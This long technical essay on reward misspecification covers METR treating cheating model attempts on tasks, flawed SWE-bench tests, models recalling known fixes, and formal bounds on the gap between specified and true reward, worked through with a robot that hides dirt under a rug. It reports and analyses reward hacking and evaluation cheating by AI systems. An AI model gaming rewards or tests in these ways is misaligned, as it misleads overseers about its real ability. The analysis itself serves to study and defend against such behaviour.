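| Count as failure | 5/10 = 0.50 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
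| Count as success | 8/10 = 0.80 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For the invented model, the property "the expected pass rate is at least 0.7" is false under the first treatment and true under the last two. If cheats count as successes, the property does not reflect that three of the eight passes provide no evidence about whether the model can do the work. A cheat that METR's checks do not detect counts as a success under every treatment.

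METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but this can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing systems.

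#### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and its fix passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents an audit of 138 problems an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

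In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

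The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no repair based on the description alone could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%. The property "the expected pass rate is at most 0.84" would then hold even for a model that repaired every described fault correctly, so it would not be evidence of limited ability. This matters because OpenAI had been using the benchmark to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models.

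Other errors produced undeserved passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to an option that the tests required but the description did not, and it had apparently learned of the option from the project's release notes. All the leading models in the audit could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. A lower bound on the pass rate would not distinguish such recall from programming skill. Undeserved passes and undeserved failures can partly cancel across a benchmark, so a plausible average is weak evidence that the individual scores are right.

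OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human judgment found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The reviews found that some tests were too strict and others checked too little, so incomplete repairs passed. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

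Faulty tests do more damage in training, because the system learns to do whatever passes them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which the developers made 305 corrections across 114 collections of training tasks. One public collection, SWE-Gym, left the original repair in the project's version history, where a model could find it. If a model copied the repair each time, a lower bound of 0.95 on its expected pass rate could be true even though the model had never repaired a fault itself.

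## When a bound on the specified reward also bounds the true one

At every step of a run, the specified reward equals the true reward plus the reward gap. The relation still holds after adding up the steps and averaging over all runs, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. For any fixed policy, therefore,

E[true reward] = E[specified reward] − E[reward gap],

provided that these expected values are finite. A lower bound on the specified reward and an upper bound on the gap together give a lower bound on the true reward.

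All three means must be for the same policy, because the policy determines how often a run passes through states with a large gap. Laidlaw and colleagues write the expected discounted reward as a sum over state-action pairs, with each pair's reward multiplied by the discounted frequency with which the policy visits that pair. A gap of 100 in a state that no run enters therefore has no effect on the means.

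The robot's expected values over three steps are:

| Policy | Specified reward | Gap | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Clean once, then cover any remaining dirt | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cover immediately | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The bound of 1.25 on the specified reward across all policies is correct for every row, but a robot that covers the dirt immediately earns a true reward of 0.

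### A limit on the gap at every step

Suppose the specified reward exceeds the true reward by at most ε at each step. The expected true reward can then fall short of the expected specified reward by at most the following amounts.

| Property | Largest error | Example with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| `I=k` | ε | 0.01 |
| `C<=k` | kε | 1 for k = 100 |
| Discounted reward with factor γ | ε / (1 − γ) | 1 for γ = 0.99 |
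| `F target` | ε × expected number of steps to the target | 0.02 for a mean of 2 steps |

The discounted error is the sum ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε / (1 − γ). This quantity also appears in the simulation lemma, a standard bound on how far errors in a model can change the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that no smaller bound holds in general. They also treat errors in the transition probabilities, which add to the total. If only the reward is wrong, their example reduces to two machines, one that earns 1 at every step forever and one that earns 1 − ε. Their discounted totals differ by exactly ε / (1 − γ).

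For a reward accumulated up to a target, the expected number of steps is a reward property, so a model checker can compute it. If the bound has to cover every policy, the designers need the maximum over all policies. The error can be large when the system takes many steps to reach the target. If cleaning succeeds once in a million attempts, a gap of 0.001 per step between the specified and true rewards can add up to 1,000 before the robot finishes.

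A lower bound on a benefit roughly holds for the true benefit if the specified reward doesn't overstate it by much, and an upper bound on a cost roughly holds for the true cost if the specified reward doesn't understate it by much. Suppose a device's meter reads at most 0.1 joules too low at each step, and a model checker proves that the expected metered energy over 100 steps is at most 600 joules. The true expected energy is then at most 610 joules, even if the meter sometimes reads far too high.

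A limit of this kind suits a measuring instrument with a known tolerance, but not the robot, whose sensor is exactly right in "dirty" and "binned" and wrong by 1 in "covered". With ε = 1, the error over three steps could be as large as 3, so the bound of 1.25 guarantees only a true reward of at least −1.75. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy has a specified reward of at least 8.18, but the error could be as large as 10, so the bound on the true reward is again negative. The designers already know that the true reward is never negative, so they learn nothing from either calculation. To guarantee a true reward of at least 1 over three steps, they would need ε to be at most 0.25 / 3, or about 0.083.

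Other misspecified rewards have no finite ε. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases the specified and true rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, such as those where cars are stuck on the ramp in the traffic simulator. These cases violate the assumption, made in some research on robust MDPs, that the two rewards differ by at most a constant.

### Wrong targets and endless runs

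The formula for `F target` assumes that both rewards stop accumulating at the same moment. Suppose the designers want to limit the time until the dirt is in the bin, and check `R{"steps"}<=2 [ F s>0 ]`. The property is true for every policy. The reward structure correctly counts each step as 1, so ε is 0. But under covering, the expected number of steps to "binned" is infinite by PRISM's convention. Because the error comes entirely from the target, no multiple of ε can account for it.

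The bound can be corrected by a finite amount if a run that stops at the wrong target would later reach the right one. Suppose the robot covers the dirt with probability at most 0.05, and someone then finds the dirt and puts it in the bin after 10 more steps on average. The expected time to the bin is at most 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 steps. If the designers can prove that the robot never enters "covered", the two targets coincide and the bound needs no correction.

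Without a target, a step limit or a discount, even a tiny per-step gap between specified and true reward can add up to an infinite difference if it persists. The robot's total specified reward is infinite under every policy, so any finite lower bound on it holds, even though the total true reward under covering is 0. A long-run average stays finite, and a gap of at most ε per step changes it by at most ε. This bound is still too loose for the robot, because covering gives an average specified reward of 1 and an average true reward of 0.

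### Counting the steps under the rug

The crude calculation for the robot fails because it assumes a gap of 1 at every step, whereas the gap is 1 only in "covered". Over three steps, the expected gap is therefore the expected number of those steps that the robot spends in "covered". This number is an ordinary cumulative reward, and the designers can add a reward structure for it to the model file:

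```
rewards "gap"
  s=2 : 1;
endrewards
```

If `R{"gap"}<=δ [ C<=3 ]` holds for a set of policies, every policy in that set has an expected true reward of at least 1.25 − δ. For the original model, the query `R{"gap"}max=? [ C<=3 ]` returns 2, because the robot can cover the dirt immediately. The guaranteed minimum is then −0.75, which is worthless, but no valid minimum could be above 0 because the set includes a policy with a true reward of 0.

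Suppose the robot's software blocks "cover" at the first step. The largest expected gap is then 0.5, for a robot that cleans once and covers whatever is left, so every remaining policy has a true reward of at least 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. The actual minimum is 1. The guarantee is lower because it combines the lowest specified reward, which comes from always cleaning, with the largest gap, which comes from cleaning once and then covering.

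PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* page describes queries that avoid this loss by considering both rewards under one policy. The query `multi(R{"specified"}max=? [ C<=3 ], R{"gap"}<=0.5 [ C<=3 ])` computes the greatest specified reward among policies with an expected gap of at most 0.5. PRISM currently supports only transition rewards in such queries, so the designers must first move each state's reward to the transitions that leave it. The result is 1.5, so the policy that attains it is guaranteed a true reward of at least 1. Always cleaning has a higher true reward, 1.25, but the query doesn't select it because its specified reward is lower.

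A reward can be wrong in many states at once. Mertens, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains*, compute the average number of times a run visits each state. For a single state, this is the expected total reward when that state has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. Calculating this separately for every state would be slow, so they solve one system of equations for all states. The expected number of visits to a state is the probability of starting there plus the expected visits to each predecessor, weighted by the probability of moving from that predecessor to the state. Their implementation in Storm gives lower and upper bounds on the results and can handle models with millions of states.

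Suppose a policy spends an average of 2 steps per run in a dim corridor, where the sensor overstates the reward by at most 0.1 per step. It also crosses a reflective floor an average of 0.3 times per run, where the overstatement is at most 1 each time. The expected gap between the specified and true rewards is then at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. If the designers later revise an estimate of the overstatement, they only need to redo this sum. The expected number of visits is infinite for any state that a run can reach and then keep returning to forever, such as "covered". For those states the designers need a step limit, which they can add to the model with a step counter.

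### An exact identity in a cleaning gridworld

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) applied the same idea to a trained agent. The world is a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt and one bin. A robot can move, vacuum up dirt, drop it in the bin or cover it with a rug. It can carry only one unit at a time. The specified reward comes from a sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt, including those covered by a rug. The true reward counts units delivered to the bin.

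Osei also defined a cost, which is 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. In every episode,

proxy total = true total + cost total,

where the proxy total is the increase in the sensor's count over the episode. The proof follows each unit of dirt to the end of the episode:

| What happens to the dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
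| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It stays on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, the proxy equals the sum of the other two entries, so the same is true of the totals over all the dirt. (Osei's proof lists only the first three cases, but dirt left on the floor adds nothing to any total.) The cost therefore equals the reward gap over the episode, and the designers can compute it without observing the true reward.

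If some mechanism keeps the cost at or below K in every episode, the true total is at least the proxy total minus K in each episode, not only on average. With K = 1, an episode in which the sensor's count rises by 3 must include at least two deliveries. Osei suggests enforcing the limit by ending the episode or blocking actions once the cost reaches K. A limit of 0 would require more than blocking "cover", because the robot could still pick up dirt too late to deliver it.

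Osei subtracted 2 from the training reward for each unit of cost rather than testing a hard limit. This penalty discourages the behaviour without ruling it out. The baseline agent, trained without the penalty, covered two units of dirt and delivered none, so its totals were 2 = 0 + 2. The penalised agent delivered two units and covered none, with totals of 3 = 2 + 1.

Two reported details don't fit these totals. A cost of 1 without any covering means the penalised agent ended the episode carrying dirt, although Osei describes its policy as free of abandonment. Osei also gives a final sensor count of 23 for both agents, but the count starts at 20, so the baseline agent's proxy total of 2 should have produced 22. The proof of the identity doesn't depend on these measurements.

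The comparison is also weak evidence that the penalty alone changed the behaviour, because the penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the baseline's.

Both agents trained and ran on a single fixed layout, and Osei does not claim that the learned behaviour would transfer to another. The identity, however, holds on any layout with the same rules. Osei also ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that covered dirt and one that delivered it. Their final sensor counts averaged 24.0 and 23.9, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6. A verified lower bound of 23 on the expected final count would hold for both policies.

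### Naming the gap

Osei could write an exact cost because the gridworld's rules allow only four outcomes for a unit of dirt. With slightly different rules, the same cost would be wrong. If the robot could carry two units and ended the episode holding both, the gap would be 2 but the cost would be only 1. If it could push dirt out of the sensor's range, the proxy would rise by 1 while the true reward and the cost stayed at 0. A model checker would still compute the expected cost correctly, but a designer who subtracted it from the proxy would overestimate the true reward.

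To use a gap reward, someone has to identify every kind of state in which the specified reward is too high and put an upper bound on the excess. The model must also distinguish those states from others, which the robot's model does even though its sensor does not.

An overestimate of the gap is enough, so the designers don't need to know the true reward exactly. If they could write down the true reward, they could query it directly and would not need the gap. For example, if they disagree about whether hidden dirt is worth 0 or 0.5, a gap of 1 in "covered" gives a valid guarantee either way. In states where the specified reward is too low, they can set the gap to 0, which keeps the guarantee valid and satisfies PRISM's requirement that accumulated rewards be non-negative.

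When people can't specify the gap, some researchers estimate it from other signals. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures a policy's misalignment as the average absolute size of the gap over the states and actions it visits. The training method gives less weight to a reward where the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or human annotators do. It assumes that the expected size of the gap is at most some increasing function of these two disagreements. Singha does not prove this, and it could fail when a mess is hidden. If every annotator sees a photograph of a tidy rug and rates the room as clean, their disagreement is zero while the gap is 1.

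### Policies close to a known one

Designers who can't limit the gap state by state may still know how large it is under a policy they have observed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) limits how much the expected gap can change when the policy changes. If the gap always lies in an interval of width M, its expected value changes by at most

M × √(d / 2),

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old. For each outcome, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and d is the mean of these logarithms under the new policy. The proof has two steps. The expected gap changes by at most M times the total variation distance between the two behaviours, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(d / 2).

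The paper considers systems that give one output for each input, but the argument also works when the output is a whole run. Suppose the designers have observed a robot that, whenever it sees dirt, cleans it with probability 0.9 and covers it with probability 0.1. Over three steps, its expected gap is 0.245. The designers want to install a policy that always cleans. Each choice to clean is 1 / 0.9 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, which contributes ln(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.105 to the divergence. The new policy makes an average of 1.5 choices that can affect the total, so d ≈ 0.158. The gap of a run lies between 0 and 2, so M = 2 and the expected gap can rise by at most 0.56. The new policy's true reward is therefore at least 1.25 − 0.245 − 0.56 ≈ 0.44.

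That is a valid guarantee, but far below the actual value of 1.25. For a switch to always covering, the formula allows an increase of about 2.15, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 2. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* acknowledges that the bound can be loose and doesn't guarantee improvement in the task. It also warns that the divergence must describe behaviour. Limiting the number of edits to a system's instructions is not enough, since a short edit can completely change what the system does.

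Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't require any limit on the gap in individual states. It uses the correlation r between the two rewards over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Let S and T be the expected specified and true rewards of a new policy, S₀ and T₀ those of the base policy, and σ_S and σ_T the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. For r > 0,

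(T − T₀) / σ_T ≥ (1 / r) × [ (S − S₀) / σ_S − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

The χ² term measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is large if the new policy often visits state-action pairs that the base policy rarely visited. The rewards here are discounted and multiplied by 1 − γ, so the robot's values lie between 0 and 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a base policy that cleans with probability 0.9, the correlation is about 0.66. For a new policy that always cleans, the theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.41, and the actual value is 0.82. For a policy that always covers, the guaranteed minimum is only −0.38, and the actual value is 0.

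To use the theorem, the designers must know the correlation and the true reward's mean and standard deviation under the base policy, which they could estimate by having people check under the rug. The theorem also excludes any policy that takes actions or enters states that the base policy never does. If the base policy always cleans, the specified and true rewards agree perfectly on everything it does, so r = 1, but this correlation gives no information about a robot that covers the dirt.

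### Different rewards with the same ranking

Two rewards can differ greatly at individual steps and still rank every policy in the same order. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied this for reward shaping, which many of the published driving rewards used. In potential-based shaping, the designers choose a potential Φ(s) for each state s, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. A transition from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

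γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Most of these extra rewards cancel along a run, because each transition adds the potential of the state it enters and the next transition subtracts it. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping changes the discounted total over N steps by exactly γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last-state term shrinks to zero over an infinite run. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shaping then adds the same constant to the expected reward of every policy from a given initial state.

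Suppose the robot's specified reward is its true reward plus a shaping term, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of −5 in the "dirty" state and 0 elsewhere. The constant is 5.

| Policy | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 8.18 | 13.18 |
| Clean once, then cover any remaining dirt | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Cover immediately | 0 | 5 |

The policies rank the same in both columns, but a numerical threshold means something different in each. Under the shaped reward, every policy satisfies "the expected reward is at least 5", including one that never bins any dirt. To recover a bound on the true reward, the designers must subtract 5, so a shaped reward of at least 13 guarantees a true reward of at least 8. The crude formula, ε / (1 − γ), would be much too pessimistic here. The gap reaches 5 on the step that leaves "dirty", so the formula gives 50, ten times the actual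 difference.

The cancellation can fail if runs stop early. Grześ gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the first earns a shaped reward of 109 and entering the second earns 900, so shaping makes the end state with no reward look better.

A step limit can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers shape the robot's true reward with a potential of 20 whenever the sensor reads clear and 0 in "dirty", and check `C<=3` without discounting. Always cleaning then earns 1.25 + 0.875 × 20 = 18.75, while covering earns 0 + 20 = 20. Grześ proves that setting the potential to 0 in whatever state a run ends fixes this, and the robot's totals then return to 1.25 and 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*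 (2025) states the same condition for tasks that end in a terminal state.

Osei used shaping in episodes of 40 steps and argued that it could not create a new difference between the specified and true objectives, whatever the potential, but omitted the condition on the final state. The effect was probably small, because the discount factor was 0.95 and the shaping scale was 0.2. If a robot is 8 cells from its goal when the episode ends, the leftover term is about 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.2 × 8 ≈ 0.2 in size, compared with a reward of 1 for removing a unit of dirt from view.

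Multiplying a reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a factor and potential-based shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding any reward other than potential-based shaping can change the best policy in some model. Gleave and colleagues also define EPIC, a distance between rewards that removes the effect of shaping and then measures how strongly the two rewards correlate. Equivalent rewards have an EPIC distance of 0.

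Even when the EPIC distance is 0, a verified bound on the specified reward may have to be converted before it applies to the true one. If the specified reward is λ times the true reward plus shaping, a lower bound b on the specified reward gives a lower bound of (b + Φ(first state)) / λ on the true reward. If the robot's designers double the true reward and keep the potential of −5 in "dirty", always cleaning has a specified reward of about 21.4, and a verified bound of 21 guarantees a true reward of at least (21 − 5) / 2 = 8. The designers have to get λ and Φ(first state) from whoever wrote the reward, because the EPIC distance is 0 for any positive λ and any potential.

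## Why choosing the best-scoring policy weakens the guarantee

Designers often learn about the reward gap by watching existing behaviour, then install the policy with the highest specified reward. Suppose 999 of the robot's 1,000 candidate policies always clean and one covers the dirt immediately. Over three steps, the expected gap is 0 for each cleaning policy and 2 for the covering policy, so the average gap is 0.002. If the designers pick 50 candidates at random and look under the rug, they have a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. But the expected specified reward is 1.25 for each cleaning policy and 2 for the covering policy, so the designers install the only candidate with a gap.

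The average of 0.002 was correct for a policy picked at random, but the designers picked the one with the highest score. The specified reward is the true reward plus the gap, so a policy can top the list because its true reward is high or because its gap is large. Before relying on the list, the designers need to know whether ranking the policies by true reward could give a different order.

### Unhackable rewards

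Choosing by score would be safe if a rise in the specified reward never lowered the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable over a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite orders, and as unhackable otherwise. One of two unhackable rewards may still treat two policies as equal while the other prefers one of them. The robot's rewards are hackable because the specified reward ranks covering above always cleaning and the true reward ranks it below.

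Some imperfect rewards pass this test. In an example from the paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the specified reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and each policy fixes in advance which rooms to clean. A policy with a higher specified reward cleans at least one more of those two rooms. At worst, it skips a kitchen that the other policy cleans, so its true reward is never lower. If the specified reward counts only the attic, it fails the test, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a reward can leave out details if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it includes.

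The reward for the attic and bedroom can also give a higher score to the worse policy once policies may randomise. A policy that cleans only the attic has a specified reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic with probability 0.9, has a specified reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite MDP. If two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies, either they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is easiest for policies with memory, which can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two other policies:

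1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both. For the house, cleaning everything earns 2 specified and 3 true, and cleaning nothing earns 0 under both.
2. Take any other policy, such as cleaning only the attic, which earns 1 under both. A mixture that cleans everything with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise has the same specified reward. To match the true reward, the probability must be 1/3.
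3. Choose a probability halfway between these, 5/12. This mixture earns about 0.83 specified and 1.25 true, so the specified reward ranks it below cleaning only the attic and the true reward ranks it above.
4. To avoid such a reversal, the two probabilities in step 2 must be equal for every policy. Both rewards then put all policies in the same order.

Memoryless policies can't remember a coin toss, so the proof for them uses geometry. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, a small step from any interior point can raise one and lower the other.

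This argument holds even within a small region of policies, so discarding the low-scoring ones does not help. In the house example, several policies have a specified reward within 0.1 of the maximum of 2. One of them cleans the attic and bedroom, and its specified and true rewards are both 2. Another always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic with probability 0.95. Its specified reward is 1.95, but its true reward is 2.95.

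For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in the set behave differently, then every true reward has an unhackable specified reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To find it, they start with the true reward and gradually change it into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies, along a path that never passes through a constant reward. Two policies must tie before their order reverses, and the reward at the first tie is unhackable.

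A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and a model checker can usually find the best value for a reachability reward among them. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable reward exists, and the designers' reward may not be unhackable. The robot has only two relevant policies of this kind, and the worse one scores higher on its sensor.

A ranking of policies by verified specified reward is therefore exact, but it can still differ from their ranking by true reward. To check a shortlist directly, the designers would need the true reward of every policy on it, and they could then rank the policies by those values instead. Without them, the designers need an argument about the task, like the one about the kitchen.

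The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Two rewards are hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or training would never produce either policy. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show whether optimising a particular reward will do harm, or how much.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why training on an imperfect reward often helps at first and does harm later.

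Suppose a larger room contains plenty of dirt and the robot has ten minutes. It needs two minutes to bin a unit of dirt and one minute to cover one, and it may also stand idle. The specified reward is the number of units binned or covered, and the true reward is the number binned. Training starts with a policy that on average bins one unit and covers one, then always changes the policy in the direction that raises the specified reward fastest.

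| Stage of training | Binned (true reward) | Covered | Specified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Idle time runs out | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| End | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first the robot bins and covers more by using its idle time. Once that runs out, it can raise the specified reward only by covering instead of binning, since covering is twice as fast. The specified reward keeps rising while the true reward falls to 0. Designers who verified each stage would find a higher specified reward every time.

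The general explanation is similar. Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy by a list of the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The lists for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners come from deterministic policies. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space. If the directions of the specified and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, training that starts inside the solid raises both rewards at first. When training reaches a face, it has to change direction and continue along that face, which still raises the specified reward but may lower the true one.

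After each further turn, the same change in behaviour raises the specified reward by less. Karwowski and colleagues prove this for steepest ascent, the idealised training method in the example, and expect most training methods to behave roughly the same way. As the gain shrinks, more of the rewards that resemble the specified one would decrease along the new direction, so the risk grows as training continues.

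"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how often the true reward rises and then falls as a policy is optimized for a specified reward. The experiments used grids, trees and randomly generated MDPs. They blended a random true reward with a second random reward in different proportions to make specified rewards at various distances from the true one. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, counting drops of any size. Because these were random rewards in small environments, the figure isn't an estimate of how often rewards written by engineers fail this way.

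#### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall. The designers supply an angle θ and assume that the directions of the specified and true rewards differ by no more than this. They stop before the first training step for which

(gain in specified reward) / (distance between the old and new policies) < sin θ × ‖R‖.

The distance is between the two policies' lists of frequencies. ‖R‖ is the length of the specified reward vector after removing any part that cannot affect how policies compare. If a step does not meet this threshold, it would lower at least one reward within the angle θ.

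In the ten-minute example, let a policy's two coordinates be the numbers of units it bins and covers. The specified reward then has direction (1, 1) and the true reward has direction (1, 0), so the angle between them is 45 degrees and the threshold is sin 45° × √2 = 1. The first leg of training raises the specified reward by 1.41 per unit of distance, so it may proceed. The second leg raises it by only 0.45, so the designers stop when the idle time runs out, with 3.33 units binned, whereas the best possible policy bins 5.

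If the designers had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.25, and training would have continued to the end, where the robot bins nothing. Karwowski and colleagues warn that setting the angle too low can remove the protection entirely. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments of the true reward, or from the method and data used to learn the specified reward.

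The rule gives the best worst-case true reward along the training path if the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking. Otherwise, it still prevents a fall in true reward but may stop at a poor point. In the experiments, which supplied the correct angle, it prevented every fall. The average loss was 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against every possible true reward within the angle.

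### Average error and regret

Designers who learn a reward from data usually test it on more data of the same kind. Suppose they test the robot's sensor reward on records in which the robot spends 0.1% of its time in "covered". The sensor reward is off by 1 in that state and correct in all others, so its average error on these records is 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9, always cleaning earns a true reward of 8.18. The policy with the highest specified reward covers the dirt immediately and earns a true reward of 0.

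The loss of 8.18 is the policy's regret, the true reward lost by not following the best policy. If the records contained a tenth as much covering, the average error would fall to 0.0001 and the regret would stay the same. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, shows that a low average error can coexist with high regret. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that this happens because a test result applies only to the distribution of the test data, and optimising the reward changes that distribution.

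#### EPIC

A distance between rewards can do better than an average error if it limits the regret. Gleave and colleagues proved such a limit for EPIC, which measures the correlation ρ between two rewards, apart from shaping, over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect opposition. If D is the distance between the specified and true rewards, a policy that is optimal for the specified reward has a regret of at most

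16 × K × ‖T‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where ‖T‖ measures the size of the true reward.

The factor K accounts for the change in behaviour. It must be large enough that, at every time step, each transition is at most K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. A robot that covers immediately spends every later step in "covered". If that state makes up 0.1% of the coverage distribution, K is at least 1,000, and with γ = 0.9 the regret limit is at least 160,000 × ‖T‖ × D. With a uniform distribution over all transitions between three states under two actions, K is at most 18 and the multiplier is at most 2,880. Even then, the distance D must be very small for the limit to be informative.

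*STARC* raises a more basic objection, that a limit proportional to ‖T‖ is the wrong kind because designers want to know what share of the attainable true reward they might lose. Suppose both of the robot's rewards also assign 1,000 to a transition from "binned" back to "dirty", which never happens in the model. If the coverage distribution includes this transition, the shared number pushes the correlation towards 1 and the distance towards 0. The limit remains correct, because ‖T‖ grows as the distance shrinks. But covering still loses the full 8.18 that a policy could earn, and the small distance does not reflect this loss. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call a distance sound if it limits regret as a share of the attainable range, and prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment.

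#### STARC

The STARC family of distances avoids this problem by using the transition probabilities, which designers with a verified model already have. These distances remove shaping and ignore how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, provided the mean is unchanged. They then scale both rewards to a standard size and measure the distance between them. The angle used by Karwowski and colleagues is one such distance.

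Suppose the specified reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, and designers switch from A to B for that reason. The loss of true reward is then at most

U × (highest true reward − lowest true reward) × d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment and the chosen distance. This limit holds for every such pair, so it covers the policy that wins the selection. A matching lower bound shows that some pair loses at least L times the same product, for another positive constant L. A small STARC distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such lower bound, and can be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

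In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. But estimates from samples can be poor. In a simulated robot arm, one STARC distance was estimated at about 0.9 for two rewards whose actual distance was 0, although the estimates still ranked several rewards in the expected order. Using any of these distances also requires the true reward, or a proof of how far a learned reward can be from it, so they are most useful for comparing reward-learning methods on tasks where the true reward is known.

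The cleaning robot shows how much the angle can reveal. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy satisfies

specified reward = 9 − 0.1 × true reward.

For example, always cleaning gives 9 − 0.818 ≈ 8.18 and covering gives 9 − 0 = 9. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the angle between them is 180 degrees. Yet the previous section's correlation of 0.66 under the base policy might have reassured the designers.

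### Staying close to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues accept that a proxy reward may be reliable only for familiar behaviour. They require it to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Avoiding reward hacking in this sense is a weaker requirement than unhackability, because the proxy can rank some policies in the wrong order as long as the optimised policy earns at least as much true reward as the base policy.

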